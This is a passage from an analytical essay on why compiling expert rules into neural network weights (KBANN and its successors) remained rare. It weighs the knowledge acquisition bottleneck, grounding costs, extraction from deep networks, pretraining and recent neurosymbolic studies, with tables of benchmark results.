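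Later work supports this explanation, because much of it avoids asking experts for rules. Many knowledge graphs already exist, and their spread accounts for much of the growth in injection methods after 2010. *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes tests with up to 500 rules, but the program AMIE found the rules for all the larger datasets. Compiling rules into a network did not make them easier to obtain, so the knowledge acquisition bottleneck remained.

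### Less benefit with more data

KBANN's lead over a standard network shrank as the training set grew, and on splice junctions it eventually disappeared. Needing a few dozen fewer labelled promoter sequences was valuable when the whole dataset had 106, but the time an expert spends writing rules is hard to justify once thousands of labelled sequences are available.

Towell and Shavlik's comparison with C4.5, which started without rules, also suggests that KBANN's advantage shrinks as training data grows. With about 95 promoter sequences for training, the rules extracted from KBANN were significantly more accurate than those from C4.5. With 900 splice-junction sequences, there was no significant difference between C4.5, the extracted rules and the KBANN network. The tasks differ, so the amount of data may not be the only cause. Towell and Shavlik also tested LINUS, a system that gives C4.5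 the truth value of each conclusion in the domain theory as an extra input. It was not significantly better than plain C4.5 on either task.

Rules can still help when there is plenty of data. *Grounding Methods* reports that, on 310,079 facts from the knowledge graph Freebase, rules raised the score for predicting missing facts from 25.9 to 34.7. The score is 100 if the right answer always ranks first and 50 if it always ranks second. However, AMIE had found these rules, so the gain does not show that an expert's knowledge remains valuable.

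### One unit for every fact

The rules determine how many units a compiled network has. This is not a serious problem for propositional rules, because an expert system with several thousand rules would need several thousand units, which is a small network by present standards.

Rules about relations are much more expensive. McCarthy's rule for a butler's pantry has three variables, for the pantry, the kitchen and the dining room:

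    pantry(X) ← adjoins(X, Y), kitchen(Y), adjoins(X, Z), dining_room(Z)

For a complex of buildings with 1,000 rooms, copying this one rule for every choice of rooms requires:

| Part of the network | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs for *adjoins* | 1,000 × 1,000 | 1 million |
| Inputs for *kitchen* and *dining_room* | 2 × 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Hidden units, one per copy of the rule | 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 | 1 billion |
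| Links, five per copy | 5 × 1 billion | 5 billion |
| Outputs for *pantry* | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At four bytes per weight, the links alone take up 20 gigabytes. KBANN would also link every input to every hidden unit, which adds about 10^15 links. A fourth variable would multiply the number of hidden units by another thousand.

Nearly all of these copies are useless. If each room adjoins four others, only 4 × 4 = 16 choices of Y and Z per room satisfy both *adjoins* conditions, or 16,000 copies in total. Many current systems therefore create only the copies whose conditions are already known facts. But if nobody recorded that two rooms adjoin, the network has no unit for the copy that needs this fact.

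*Grounding Methods* measured this trade-off. A workstation could not create every copy within ten hours, even for a family-relationships dataset with only 104 people and 48 rules. On a WordNet dataset, one system scored 44.2 after 7.3 hours of training when it used only copies whose conditions were all known. When each copy was allowed one unknown condition, provided another rule could derive it, the score rose to 45.6, but training took 20.7 hours.

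Copying helps explain why compiling remained mostly propositional. Other ways of encoding first-order rules did not solve the problem either. In 2015, d'Avila Garcez, Hitzler, Lamb and colleagues conceded that these encodings had worked only in small examples and that attempts to make them useful in practice had failed. But copying cannot explain why propositional compiling also remained rare, since propositional networks were small and took little computation to train.

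### Extraction from deeper networks

Most of the 81 extraction methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers. On deeper networks, DeepRED often ran out of memory, and ECLAIRE could not describe the letter network faithfully.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues also describe a problem that more computing power would not solve. Methods that write rules for each unit assume that each unit stands for a meaningful concept. But networks usually spread a concept over many units, and each unit helps to represent many concepts. The rules may therefore need to be written in terms of patterns across groups of units.

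The dates only partly fit this explanation. Ciatto and colleagues list 24 methods from the 1990s that read the weights of neural networks, about 10 from the 2000s and two from the 2010s, so the decline began while most networks were still shallow. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest that interest in neural networks as a whole had fallen. Depth better explains the 2010s, when neural networks were popular again but hardly anyone published new methods of this kind.

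Closed-box extraction still works on deep networks, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues consider it the most suitable approach for them. But it cannot recover intermediate rules, so it cannot complete the cycle.

### Background knowledge from pretraining

KBANN's rules gave a network useful starting weights. Pretraining does the same without anyone writing rules. A model learns from a large amount of unlabelled text, and then needs relatively few labelled examples for a particular task. The splice-junction rules came from standard biology textbooks, which are the kind of text language models learn from. Language models also partly answer McCarthy's question about how a network could immediately use a new rule of pronunciation. A user can state the rule in the prompt, although the model may not always follow it.

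Pretraining transformers on text became common only after about 2018, when compiled networks had already been rare for decades, so it cannot explain the early history. It also did not end research on injection, as the 40 methods from 2020 to 2023 show. It more plausibly explains why someone with few labelled examples would not choose KBANN today. A direct test would give a compiled network and a pretrained model the same small training set, but the original KBANN experiments took place long before such models existed.

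Pretraining also supplies only knowledge that appears in the training data. The wiring of a particular power plant, for example, may be documented only in its operator's files.

### The defenders' answer

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026), whose 17 authors include d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, argues that the original reasons for combining networks and logic still apply. Many real tasks have little data, and knowledge can reduce the amount a network needs. Methods for verifying networks often rely on simplified assumptions or heavy computation. Networks are also hard to explain, which matters most when their decisions are high-risk. The paper adds that language models still make things up four years after the release of ChatGPT.

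These are good reasons to combine networks with symbolic methods, but not necessarily to compile rules into weights. Verification is the clearest case. One method that Chiatti and colleagues describe adds a final layer that gives forbidden outputs a probability of zero. In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, the proof language Lean checks every proof. In both cases, the guarantee comes from a part of the system that training cannot change. KBANN offers no such guarantee for its trainable rules, because it is designed to let training change them.

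The need for explanation also remains. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposes a particular intermediate result. They point to improvements over purely neural systems in learning from little data, but the harder comparison today is with pretrained models. Their definition of the field is broad enough to include both systems that search with the help of a network and language models that call other programs, so the success of those systems is little evidence for compiled rules.

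Their account of industry suggests another reason why compiling did not spread. Commercial products usually combine neural networks with ordinary program code that contains the rules. Chiatti and colleagues call this code "brittle" and want to replace it with more principled methods, but they concede that companies release products without them. Program code has two advantages over compiled rules: a programmer can change a rule by editing a line, and training the network does not alter it. Towell and Shavlik had already suggested in 1993 that people rarely used networks to refine knowledge because doing so took three separate steps.

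### Rule insertion in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still insert rules into networks, but the recent examples are studies rather than products. Chiatti and colleagues describe industrial systems only in general terms and name no product with rules compiled into its weights.

*Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) reviews methods for anticipating when machines will need repair. One of its categories covers knowledge "compiled" into a network's nodes and includes the Logical Neural Network, which Ryan Riegel and colleagues introduced in 2020. This network has units for "and", "or" and "not", and weights that express the model's confidence in each rule. According to the review, such networks are attractive because their rules relate directly to how a machine behaves, which can help engineers find the cause of a fault.

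*Learning to Reason* (2026) names KBANN as an early example and builds rules into an image-recognition model as a trainable module. As in KBANN, the training examples have labels only for the final answer, and the rules guide how the model learns the intermediate concepts.

*Dual-Mind World Models* (2025) applies logic to scheduling in wireless networks. Small neural networks learn to act as "and", "or" and "not", and training penalizes them when the two sides of a logical identity give different results. *Modal Logical Neural Networks for Financial AI* (2026) applies modal networks to finance.

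The experiments in *Grounding Methods* show how large such systems can get. The table compares the result of a standard method for predicting missing facts with the best result after adding rules.

| Data | Objects | Rules | Score without rules | Best score with rules | Training time without rules | Training time with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family relationships | 104 | 48 | 85.9 | 94.0 | 13 minutes | 2.7 hours |
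| WordNet | 40,943 | 17 | 42.7 | 45.6 | 18 minutes | 20.7 hours |
| Freebase | 14,505 | 500 | 25.9 | 34.7 | not reported | not reported |

In the systems with the best scores, all copies of a rule share one small set of weights, whereas a compiled propositional network would give each copy its own. This lets a system apply what it learns from one family or group of words to the others. Even so, adding 17 rules to the WordNet system made training take about 70 times as long and raised the score by 2.9 points.
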